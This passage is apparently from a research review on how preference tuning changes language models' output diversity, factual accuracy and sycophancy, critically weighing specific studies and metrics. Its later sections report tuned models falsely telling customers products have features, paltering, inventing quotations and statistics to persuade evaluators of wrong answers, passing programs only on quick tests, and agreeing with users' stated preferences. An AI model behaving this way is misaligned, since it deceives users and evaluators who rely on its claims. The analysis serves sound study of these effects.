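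This result is weaker for preference tuning than for post-training as a whole. The gain from SFT to reinforcement learning was large, but the gain from SFT to DPO was smaller and not statistically significant. The comparison with reinforcement learning also seems to rest on Tülu 3, whose last stage rewarded checkable answers. The paper's pairwise formula counts a working program and a broken one as different, so a model could raise its score just by getting more programs to run.

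Shypula and colleagues also tested creative writing on 100 story prompts, with a language model judging quality and overlap in ideas. Preference tuning increased lexical diversity and effective semantic diversity. Before quality weighting, however, the judge's scores showed considerably more overlap in ideas among the preference-tuned models' stories than among the SFT models' stories.

The weighted score for two stories is

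quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

If quality rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the difference between the stories falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the weighted score rises from 0.15 to about 0.26. That is an improvement for a user who wants several usable stories, but the unweighted score, which fell, is a better guide to whether the model's ideas have narrowed. The wording became more varied and the ideas less so, which is roughly the opposite of what the "just style" view would predict.

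### One long answer instead of several short ones

Another possibility is that a tuned model covers in one answer what the base model spreads across several. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 questions about disputed topics, sampling five answers to each. The chat model's answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model. Its answers to the same question also shared more vocabulary. The average overlap between two answers was 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the base model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

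The researchers then used a smaller set of 50 open-ended questions to check whether the chat model had lost useful information. GPT-4 judged how much of each base answer the chat model's answer covered and how helpful the base answer was. The chat answers mostly covered the helpful base answers, and the base answers they left largely uncovered tended to be unhelpful. One chat answer could therefore contain much of what a user would have learned from several base answers.

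On the disputed questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from "distributional" pluralism, in which different answers give different views, to "Overton" pluralism, in which a single answer gives several.

Presenting both sides is often an improvement for a user who reads only one answer. It still changes what the model asserts, because "Yes" and "There are arguments on both sides" don't entail each other. It also isn't always better, since some of the questions don't call for a balanced answer, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark.

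The evidence that little useful information disappeared is also limited. GPT-4 judged usefulness, and it may have marked down a valuable point because the base model expressed it badly. The comparison covers all of post-training, not just preference tuning.

### A logical measure that barely moved

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested whether models that had learned preferences about summaries of Reddit posts could apply them to news articles. They measured the diversity of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries in three ways. Their "syntactic" measure counts distinct n-grams, so Guo and colleagues would call it lexical. The "semantic" measure uses embeddings, and the "logical" measure uses a model that predicts whether one sentence entails or contradicts another.

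Preference tuning reduced the first two. On the Reddit data, semantic diversity was 0.46 after SFT, 0.24 with DPO and 0.32 with ORPO, which combines imitation and preferences in one stage. The largest drop came when the preferred answers were summaries of the news articles written by a larger model. Semantic diversity fell to 0.07 or 0.08 with methods that learn from a fixed dataset, and the n-gram measure fell from 0.86 to 0.51. PPO and GRPO, which train on answers the model generates during training, kept more variety, with semantic diversity of 0.22 and 0.25.

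The logical measure barely moved for most methods. It is

1 − average of (p_ent − p_con)

where p_ent is the predicted probability that one sentence entails the other, p_con is the predicted probability that they contradict each other, and the average runs over pairs of sentences sampled from the summaries. It ranges from 0, when every pair is an entailment, to 2, when every pair is a contradiction. Models with SFT on news data scored 1.05 to 1.10. Even the models trained on the larger model's summaries, which had lost most of their diversity on the other measures, scored 0.88.

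The stable score is only weak evidence that tuning preserved the range of claims while narrowing the wording, because unrelated sentences also score about 1. For example, "The owner took the dog to a vet" neither entails nor contradicts "The neighbor complained about the noise". If tuning made every summary omit the neighbor, the score might hardly change, because most of the remaining pairs of sentences could still be unrelated. Summaries also have to follow their source, so they have less room to make different claims than answers to open questions do.

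Some of the collapse was clearly in form. The models trained on the larger model's summaries often began with "The article discusses" and continued with phrases like "the author argues" or "the article also recommends", whether the article was about food fads, a Greek island or football technology. This pattern appeared in about 10% of their summaries, a rate similar to the larger model's, but in only 0.2% of human summaries.

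### When ten answers count as one

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) makes the stronger claim that tuning reduces diversity of meaning. Liu sampled ten answers from a tuned version of Qwen3-14B to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into what the paper calls a single semantic cluster. On the first 200 questions, the rate was 1.0% for the base model and 28.5% for the tuned one. The average number of clusters per question fell from 9.26 to 3.58.

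However, the main method compares spelling rather than meaning. It groups two answers together if they share at least 40% of their distinct letter pairs, such as "th" and "he". In the earlier bridge example, the sentences that give 1931 and 1932 as the opening year share 32 of 34 letter pairs, counting spaces and ignoring capitals, so the method groups two contradictory claims together. The two differently worded sentences that both give 1931 share only 17 of 48, so the method separates them.

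Liu also tried methods that track meaning more closely, but their results conflict. Clustering by embeddings raised the share of questions with a single cluster from 40% to 79%. Mutual entailment, the stricter test, lowered that share on the 200-question set from 28.5% to between 6% and 9%, depending on the entailment model.

Liu argues that entailment is too strict, since ten answers may all say that swallowed watermelon seeds pass harmlessly through the body but add different details. The objection is reasonable, and the true rate may well be above 9%. But the embedding results are also unreliable. In a test on 50 questions with another model, one embedding method put all the answers in a single cluster on 94%, 78% or 14% of the questions, depending on the similarity threshold. Its cluster counts per question had almost no correlation with those of a second embedding method (r = 0.03).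 Two good measures of meaning should roughly agree on which questions have varied answers, so this seems to be a reason for caution, although Liu treats the two methods' results as independent confirmation because both found high rates overall.

The larger problem is that Liu compared base and tuned models only by letter pairs, and a low rate on that measure is weak evidence about meaning. By letter pairs, tuned Mistral 7B had a single cluster on 1.0% of questions, the same as the Qwen base model, but its rate by embeddings was 78%. The evidence supports the conclusion that Qwen's tuned answers are much more uniform in wording, but it doesn't establish how much their meanings narrowed. The letter-pair rate also depends on answer length. On 50 questions, raising the limit on each answer from 40 tokens to 200 cut the rate from 32% to 8%.

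Liu also used letter pairs to compare training stages in two series of models. One series was built on Mistral 7B and ended with DPO. The other was Tülu 3, which went through DPO and then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

| Stage | Mistral series: single cluster | Mistral series: average clusters | Tülu 3: single cluster | Tülu 3: average clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0% | 9.28 | 0.0% | 9.46 |
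| SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Final | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu attributes the collapse to DPO rather than SFT, but in the Mistral series the two reduced the average number of clusters by nearly the same amount. In Tülu 3, all answers fell into a single cluster on only one question in 200, and the stages after SFT restored most of the variety that SFT had removed. Preference tuning evidently doesn't have to make answers much more uniform, even in wording.

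### Why tuning narrows the answers

One cause of the lost variety is the tuning objective, which can turn a slight preference into near certainty even when the scores reflect the judges' preferences perfectly. Suppose a starting model tells two jokes equally often and judges prefer the first 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score gap of about 0.2. With β at 1, the objective's exact solution tells the first joke 55% of the time, matching the judges. With β at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the first joke becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the second, so the model tells it 98% of the time.

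If two answers have exactly the same score, however, the objective leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that such ties are rarer than they should be because people prefer typical text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues represent this "typicality bias" as part of the score:

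r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the starting model, which stands in for typicality, α is the strength of the bias, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this score into the tuning solution gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally useful, tuning therefore raises each one's starting probability to the power γ, so the bias breaks the tie in favor of the answer the starting model already gave most often. If a model tells five equally good jokes with probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the most likely joke rises to 62% when α equals β, and to 88% when α is three times β.

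To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. People tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

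This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but it doesn't show how strongly that preference sharpens a model's answers. The researchers estimated α from the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Two equally correct answers can also differ in usefulness, for example because the more typical one is clearer.

Diversity also falls because a model writes one token at a time, so narrowing its choice of opening narrows everything after it. Suppose a base model starts 40% of its answers to a disputed question with "Yes", 40% with "No" and 20% with "There", which nearly always leads to "There are arguments on both sides". If tuning raises the probability of "There" to 90%, almost every answer will present both sides, even if tuning doesn't change how the model continues after each opening. This explanation fits Lin and colleagues' finding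 that base and chat models differ most at the start of an answer.

The tokens before the answer can also reduce diversity. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the structural tokens of chat templates substantially restrict what tuned models write in tasks such as completing a story. Sampling at a high temperature didn't prevent the loss of diversity.

The narrowing also appears in next-token probabilities. In the Mistral series, Liu measured their entropy, which is lower when the model concentrates on fewer tokens. Average entropy was 1.175 nats in the base model, 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so DPO lowered it more than twice as much as SFT did.

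A choice between synonyms and a choice between plots can have the same entropy, so lower entropy per token doesn't necessarily mean fewer ideas. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) compared base and tuned models from three families. Semantic diversity rose almost three times as steeply with entropy per token in the tuned models as in the base models. The uncertainty that remains after tuning may therefore be more about what to say than how to say it, although this study also measured meaning with embeddings.

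### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no further training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one. The researchers reason that a model tuned to give typical responses will answer a request for one joke with the most typical joke, while a typical response to a request for five is a varied set.

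In creative writing, verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as they were when models were asked directly, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. When asked directly to name a US state, models kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for the 50 states were close to how often each state appeared in a large body of web text. The researchers found no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

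Asking for several answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for all possible answers, or worse. On a set of simple questions, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87% when the request also asked for probabilities. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the figures were 92% and 94%.

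Other changes to the prompt have had mixed results. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that simple rewordings of the prompt reliably increased measured diversity, but didn't establish whether the answers stayed as good. Guo and colleagues found that asking models to "be as creative as possible" hardly changed the diversity of the models' stories.

The success of list requests suggests that tuned models can still produce much of the variety they seem to have lost. But most people who want a joke ask for only one, and they will still get the typical joke.

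### Diversity of factual claims

Less variety is an improvement when a question has one right answer and only wrong answers disappear. It is more worrying when the evidence is divided, or when many true things are worth mentioning but every answer mentions the same few, as when every answer about the causes of a war might list the same three.

Wright and colleagues measured diversity of ideas most directly, by counting claims on 155 topics, but they included only tuned models. Lake and colleagues included a base model, but compared it only with a finished assistant. Studies by Liu and by Karouzos and colleagues examined the effect of preference tuning more directly, but neither counted claims.

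The best evidence for short factual answers is Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that Mistral 7B was much worse calibrated after DPO than after SFT alone. If the cause was overconfidence, which is usual in tuned models, then DPO gave the most common answer a larger share of the model's answers than its accuracy justified, leaving less for the alternatives. That comparison isolates preference tuning, but it doesn't show whether tuning changes which causes of a war a model includes in a long answer. Testing that would require applying Wright and colleagues' method to an SFT checkpoint and to the preference-tuned model trained from it.

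## Factual accuracy and claims made to please

When tuning narrows a model's answers to a few, those may be more or less accurate than the answers the model stops giving. Studies that measured accuracy before and after tuning have produced conflicting results. They used different preference data, and much of the conflict stems from how the preferred answers differed from the rejected ones.

### Accuracy on questions with known answers

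*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) reports one of the larger losses of accuracy. The researchers trained Llama 7B and three Pythia models (1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters) on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, first to imitate the preferred answers (SFT) and then with either PPO or DPO. At each stage, they tested the models on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, where a model had to pick the one correct answer out of four or five. Accuracy fell by 25% on average across all models and both methods, mostly during SFT.

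A model that picks a different option has changed the content of its answer, so this is evidence against the "just style" view of tuning, though it concerns SFT more than preference tuning. The 25% drop seems to be relative, like the other figures in the paper, so it could mean a fall from 32% to 24%. Random guessing would score 20% to 25%. If these small models started only a little above that, a new bias toward certain options could explain part of the drop.

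In an experiment on a larger model, SFT also reduced accuracy more than DPO did. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, tested Qwen2.5 14B Instruct on 500 TruthfulQA questions before and after further training. It picked the right answer 50.0% of the time before the training, 37.1% after more SFT and 47.2% after ordinary DPO. The drop after DPO is only 14 questions, which could be chance. In another run, the model scored 39.3% after SFT on answers labelled as factual, and DPO then raised its score to 45.2%.

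Accuracy can also stay the same when a model's confidence in its mistakes changes. *The Alignment Paradox* tested the Mistral and Tülu 3 series on 22,267 questions and reports that DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers raised the number of confident errors by up to 13.7 times. Some of these may be errors that the earlier checkpoint already made with less confidence, in which case training sharpened the answer distribution without changing the answer.

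### More true claims and more false ones

When a model writes at length instead of answering a multiple-choice question, it can make more errors simply by making more claims. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had versions of Llama 2 70B write biographies of 183 people. An automated checker split each biography into individual facts and looked them up.

| Version | True facts per biography | False facts per biography | Average share true |
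|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with five examples in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| After SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| After SFT and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Meta's Llama 2 Chat | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2% |

In this experiment, DPO rewarded following instructions well, and the SFT model was the judge. It favored long, detailed answers, and DPO made the biographies 22% longer. Each biography gained a net 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones, so about 30% of the additional claims were true, compared with 44% of the claims before DPO. The change was partly in coverage, because the model made more claims about each person, and partly in content, because many of the new claims were false.

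This is a loss of accuracy by some measures but not others. On 241 factual requests from a general benchmark, DPO raised the average share of claims that were true from 38.6% to 41.6%, but it also raised the number of false claims per answer from 29.0 to 34.6. The longer answers may be better for a reader who wants as much correct information as possible and worse for one who will repeat whatever the model writes.

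Lin, Gao and colleagues also showed that training on more accurate answers can make a model less accurate. In a pilot study with Llama 2 7B, they gave the base model retrieved documents, which raised the share of true facts in its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the model to imitate these biographies without the documents. Only 35.7% of the facts it then produced were true, compared with 37.9% for a copy trained on biographies written from memory.

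DPO made the problem much worse. When the document-based biographies were preferred over the unaided ones, the share of true facts fell to 23.5%, and false facts rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography. The researchers attribute this to the preferred biographies containing information the model didn't have, which trained it to supply facts of that kind whether or not it had learned them. When the model produced both answers in a pair without documents and the more accurate one was preferred, the share of true facts rose to 41.6%.

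### When the reward depends on accuracy

In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning reduced false claims in some subjects. They started with Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4 listed the factual errors in each model's answers and rewrote each answer, up to five times, until it found no more errors. The researchers trained a reward model to prefer the corrected answers, then used it to tune the original models with PPO.

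On general-knowledge questions, the share of answers with at least one false claim fell after tuning from 65.3% to 55.3% for Alpaca and from 64.5% to 53.8% for Vicuna. On science questions, it fell by only about one percentage point for each model. The tuned models also wrote more concisely, which lowers this share even if each claim is as likely to be false as before. If every claim has a 10% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has a 65% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with six claims has a 47% chance.

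The average share of false claims per answer is a better guide to content. On general-knowledge questions, it fell from 29.0% to 25.0% for Alpaca and from 30.3% to 25.8% for Vicuna, so the claims themselves became more accurate. On science questions, it rose slightly for Alpaca, from 13.2% to 13.8%. GPT-4 was both the corrector and the judge in this study, although its judgments on a sample of ChatGPT's answers matched human labels more than 91% of the time.

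Chaduvula and colleagues instead corrected the preferences. Judges may prefer a fluent statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia to the bare answer "Canberra", and ordinary DPO will then make the false answer more likely. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini label every answer in a preference dataset as factual or not. Wherever a false answer had beaten a factual one, they swapped the two. They also changed the DPO loss to

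−log σ(β(m − λ · Δh))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and m is how far tuning has raised the log-probability of the winner relative to that of the loser. Δh is 1 if the winner is factual and the loser isn't, and 0 otherwise, which reduces the formula to ordinary DPO. The constant λ, set to 100 in the main experiments, keeps the training signal strong on pairs that differ in accuracy. For example, if β is 0.1 and m has reached 20, the training signal to raise m further is at 12% of full strength in ordinary DPO, but at more than 99% with the added term.

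The researchers tested seven models that had already been post-trained. Ordinary DPO raised the share of answers with noticeable factual errors in five of them, for instance from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2 7B. The modified method lowered the share below its starting level in six models, including Qwen2 7B, where it fell to 8.2%. In the seventh, the small Gemma 2 2B, the share rose from 9.8% to 11.6% with the modified method and to 14.2% with ordinary DPO.

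In one comparison, researchers kept the ordinary DPO loss and the same prompts and answers, and changed only which answer was marked as preferred in the misordered pairs. This lowered Qwen2 7B's error rate from 23.8% to 17.6%, and the rate also fell in the other four models with reported results. The preferences themselves must therefore have changed how often the models made false claims, which is some of the most direct evidence that preference tuning affects content.

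The figures for ordinary DPO may be worse than a developer would normally see. The researchers balanced their data across combinations of factual and false answers, which may have left more pairs than usual in which the preferred answer was false. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the tuned models may have learned to avoid only the errors it detects. Its scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample.

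### What separates winners from losers

The conflicting results look more consistent when set beside the preferences behind them.

| Experiment | Why an answer won | Effect on claims |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju | People or models found it more helpful or harmless | Less accurate choices, mostly after SFT |
| Lin, Gao and colleagues, ordinary DPO | It followed instructions better | More true claims and many more false ones |
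| Lin, Gao and colleagues, pilot study | Its writer could consult documents | Far more false claims |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 had removed its errors | Fewer false claims in some subjects |
| Chaduvula and colleagues, modified DPO | It was never less factual than the loser | Fewer false claims in six of seven models |

In the two successful experiments, many pairs differed mainly in accuracy. GPT-4's corrected answers were edited copies of the originals, and Chaduvula and colleagues made some of their losing answers by inserting errors into factual ones. The winners in the pilot study were also more accurate than the losers, but they differed in many other ways, such as including facts the model could not have learned. A model can raise its score on such pairs by imitating the winners' detail but not their accuracy.

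Lin, Gao and colleagues designed a remedy based on their findings. For requests that need facts, SFT trains the model on its own answers, and DPO includes extra pairs ranked by a fact-checking reward model. For other requests, such as stories, training still uses human-written answers. Compared with ordinary SFT and DPO, this reduced false facts per biography from 35.0 to 28.5 and raised true ones from 24.6 to 25.9. General quality was judged about the same, with the new model's answers preferred 51.2% of the time. Asked about a little-known actress, the new model wrote a fairly short biography, while the ordinary one wrote a detailed account with many errors. Some of the gain therefore came from leaving out doubtful claims, which changed what the answers covered.

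### Claiming that a product has a feature

A reward can also favor a false claim directly, if the judge likes hearing it and has no way to check. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied this with a simulated shop. A customer sees three products and their prices and asks which has a certain feature, such as an OLED screen. Only the assistant can see the list of the products' features. For the cheapest product, the researchers listed the feature as present in 1,200 scenarios, listed it as absent in 1,200 and left it unspecified in 1,200. A language model then judged whether the assistant had claimed that this product had the feature, claimed that it didn't, or left the matter open.

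The table gives the share of answers in which Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction.

| Feature, according to the list | Llama 3 8B: before | Llama 3 8B: after | Llama 2 7B: before | Llama 2 7B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
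| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

These are changes in content. After RLHF, Llama 3 8B told customers that a product had the feature in about two thirds of the cases where the product's own list showed that it didn't. Where the list didn't mention the feature, the model usually left the matter open before RLHF and usually claimed that the product had the feature afterwards, so its level of commitment rose too. The paper's "base" models already reply like assistants in its sample conversations, so the comparison probably isolates the effect of RLHF fairly well.

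When the feature was unspecified, the odds of a positive claim from Llama 3 8B rose about 21-fold. As in the example of the two jokes, a modest preference could produce a shift this large. With β at 0.1, it would happen if judges preferred the positive claim only about 57% of the time.

To measure how closely claims followed the facts, the researchers used Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1)))

Here n is the number of answers and k is the number of categories, which is three. The chi-squared statistic, χ², measures how far the counts differ from what they would be if claims and facts were unrelated. V is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the facts fully determine the claims. For Llama 3 8B, V fell from 0.575 to 0.269, so the tuned model's claims still depended somewhat on the facts. The claim that the feature was missing made up 25.8% of its answers when the feature was absent, but only 1.2%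 when it was present.

### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues also wanted to know whether the tuned models had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. They asked each model a multiple-choice question about the feature and took the probability of the first token of its reply as its "belief". Their Bullshit Index compares these beliefs with the model's claims to customers:

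BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(q(1 − q))

In this formula, μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that only the first two are true, the index is 0.01. If it claims that only the first and last are true, the index is 1, because its claims are unrelated to its beliefs. A consistent liar, who claims that only the last two are true, also gets 0.01, because the liar's claims depend on belief as much as an honest speaker's do. However, r is negative for the liar and positive for the honest speaker.

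After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The researchers concluded that the model had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it.

This conclusion is less secure because the index can also rise when a model becomes readier to say yes. Suppose a model's beliefs in ten statements are evenly spaced from 0.05 to 0.95, and it affirms the five it believes most. Its index is 0.13. If it then denies only the statement it believes least, the index rises to 0.48, although it still believes every statement it affirms more than the one it denies. A rise of 0.285 could therefore occur even if the model's claims followed its beliefs as closely as before.

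The researchers also report indexes of 0.952 for GPT-4o mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o in scenarios that involved a product's weaknesses. These are little evidence about the effect of training, because neither model was compared with an earlier checkpoint. The truth was negative in every scenario, so beliefs may also have varied too little to show a strong correlation. The correlations printed beside these indexes are ten times too large to match them, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

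The first-token probability is also an imperfect measure of belief. It depends on how the question is worded, and post-training can make it more extreme, as the calibration studies found. A model's multiple-choice answer may also differ from what it would write in a conversation. But these problems affect only the index and the conclusion about what the model still "knows". The rise in false claims doesn't depend on any measure of belief, because the correct information was in the prompt.

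### Misleading without a false statement

A language-model judge also checked the answers for four kinds of misleading language. Paltering means using true statements to mislead, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but not its high risk. Weasel words are vague phrases, such as "many experts say", that avoid a firm statement. Unverified claims are confident assertions without support, and empty rhetoric is attractive language with no substance. The table gives the increases after RLHF, apparently in percentage points, for the shopping task, a broader set of assistant roles, and political questions.

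| Kind of language | Shopping | Other assistant roles | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |

Paltering is mainly a change in coverage, since the answer omits whatever would correct the false impression. In one example, a customer needed a television with an OLED screen. Before RLHF, the assistant answered that the panel type wasn't specified for two of the televisions. Afterwards, it answered that the same two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks". It didn't say that they had OLED screens, but a customer who had just asked for one would probably think they did.

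The rise in weasel words need not contradict the evidence that reward models penalize hedges, even though weasel words also lower commitment or make the content vaguer. Here, "could potentially" lets the assistant suggest an attractive feature without quite claiming it, and gives the customer no useful warning of doubt.

Paltering also harmed customers' choices more after RLHF. The researchers estimated how much each kind of language reduced the value that evaluators got from their purchases, holding the other three kinds fixed. The loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss associated with unverified claims barely changed. These estimates depend on the judge's labels for misleading language, which are less reliable than its labels for claims about features. People agreed poorly about what counted as misleading, with a Krippendorff's alpha between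 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge still matched the majority of them 70% to 90% of the time.

This reward was arguably built to produce such behavior. Customers couldn't see the features and had every reason to welcome good news, so a model trained to please them was likely to learn to give it. The 84.5% and 67.9% are therefore not estimates of how often ordinary assistants mislead people. The much smaller increases on the other two sets of questions are probably a better guide to how far the behavior spreads beyond the training setting. Still, preference data often come from people who haven't checked the facts, and the experiment shows how far a model's claims can shift when such people judge its answers.

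### More persuasive arguments for the same wrong answer

A study with a more ordinary reward partly answers that objection. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. After SFT, they applied PPO with one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments on this task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They also trained a programming model, which they rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of a program, as a stand-in for the quick checks that people tend to make.

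People then judged 250 outputs from each version without knowing which version had produced them. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs approved: before | Wrong outputs approved: after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
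| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after RLHF, although the models were barely more accurate. The increase in mistaken approvals wasn't due to less effort, since evaluators used their full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly more time on the tuned model's programs than on the untuned model's.

The researchers calculated the last two columns only from cases in which both versions were wrong. On a question with two options, both versions must have picked the same wrong one, so comparing their short answers would show no change. Yet people accepted the answer far more often from the tuned model. The arguments had changed. The tuned model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, which is a change in content, and picked passages that seemed to support its choice, which is a change in coverage. Its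 arguments were also more consistent, whereas the SFT model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other.

In one case, the SFT model and the tuned model both wrongly answered that redirecting money to open-access journals would increase publishers' funds. The SFT model gave a loose argument about subscriptions and fees. The tuned model presented a quotation full of figures on the economic benefits of open access, and an evaluator agreed because of the "statement and statistics". The programming model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied on their own small tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

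As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a perfect reward, given only for a correct choice or for a program that passed all the tests. They had people judge 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness now improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and mistaken approval rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, the arguments were often unconvincing, because they didn't affect the reward, and evaluators more often chose "unsure". The wrong answers therefore seem to have become so persuasive because the original training rewarded answers that looked right to a judge who could be fooled, not because of reinforcement learning in itself.

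Three minutes is too short to read a long passage carefully, so people with more time might have caught more of the fabrications. The models were also small, and the questions had only two options. But training on general preferences from Chatbot Arena produced almost the same rise in mistaken approval as training on the task-specific reward, so the effect doesn't require a reward designed to encourage deception.

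### Sycophancy by training stage

Sycophancy is agreeing with users to please them. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) measured it with 20 personal decisions that have no correct answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. One user asks neutrally, "Is Luna the better choice?" Another says, "I've settled on Luna," before asking the same question. The effect of the stated preference is the difference in how often the model answers yes. Parikh tested both options of each decision, so a model that favored Luna regardless of the user's preference would show no effect.

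Three open series of models have a checkpoint for every training stage. The table gives the effect in percentage points.

| Stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | +19 | −1 | +2 |
| SFT | +19 | +13 | +20 |
| DPO | +42 | +18 | +24 |
| Final reinforcement learning | +36 | +18 | +24 |

In the largest model, agreement with the stated preference more than doubled during DPO. The 95% intervals were 10 to 28 points after SFT and 28 to 56 after DPO. The base version of that model already leaned towards the user's choice. The two smaller models became sycophantic mostly during SFT, and their later increases are within the margin of error. SFT was also the main cause in the earlier study of models abandoning answers they had known. Preference tuning can clearly increase sycophancy, but it isn't always the main cause.

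The prompt limited replies to yes or no, so tone and format can't explain the change. A model that answers yes both to a user who has settled on Luna and to one who has settled on Willow has changed the content of its answer to suit each user. However, a "no" might be a refusal to choose rather than disagreement, and Parikh could not distinguish the two, so the figures measure only changes in agreement. They don't measure accuracy, since there is no correct name.

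The same behavior appears in current commercial models. Among 106 models, 105 agreed more often when the user stated a preference, by an average of 24 points. Many recent models agreed less often when the user asked, "Luna is the better choice, right?" GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less in that case than with the neutral question, but 48 points more when the user had settled on the name. The drop in agreement looks more like a response to a particular phrasing than a general resistance to pressure.

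Models agree more with users who sound unsure than with users who sound confident. Changing "right?" to "maybe?" raised agreement by an average of 27 points across the 106 models. None of the base checkpoints showed a clear difference between the two wordings, but all four open series that Parikh tested, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, had a gap of 10 to 28 points by the end of post-training. In Tülu 3, the gap was 13 points after SFT and 30 after DPO. Part of the gap may come from the ambiguity of "maybe", since a model could truthfully agree that either name might be better.

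## Refusals, opinions and stereotypes

In Parikh's test of sycophancy, a "no" could mean that a model favored the other name or that it declined to choose. Research on sensitive subjects has a similar ambiguity. Tuned models often don't state views that their base versions state freely, and that alone doesn't show whether the views have changed.

Suppose people ask a base model whether their country should admit more immigrants. It answers yes 48% of the time and no 32%, and gives arguments on both sides in the other 20%. Judges score yes and no equally, and balanced answers 3.58 points higher. With β at 1, that difference multiplies the weight of balanced answers by 36 relative to the others. The tuned model then gives a balanced answer 90% of the time, yes 6% and no 4%.

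Most users now read a different claim, so tuning has changed what the model asserts. But "yes" is still one and a half times as common as "no". To show that tuning had also changed this lean toward "yes", researchers would have to compare the ratio before and after tuning, using prompts that don't bring out the balanced answer, such as ones that demand a single word.

### Refusals at each training stage

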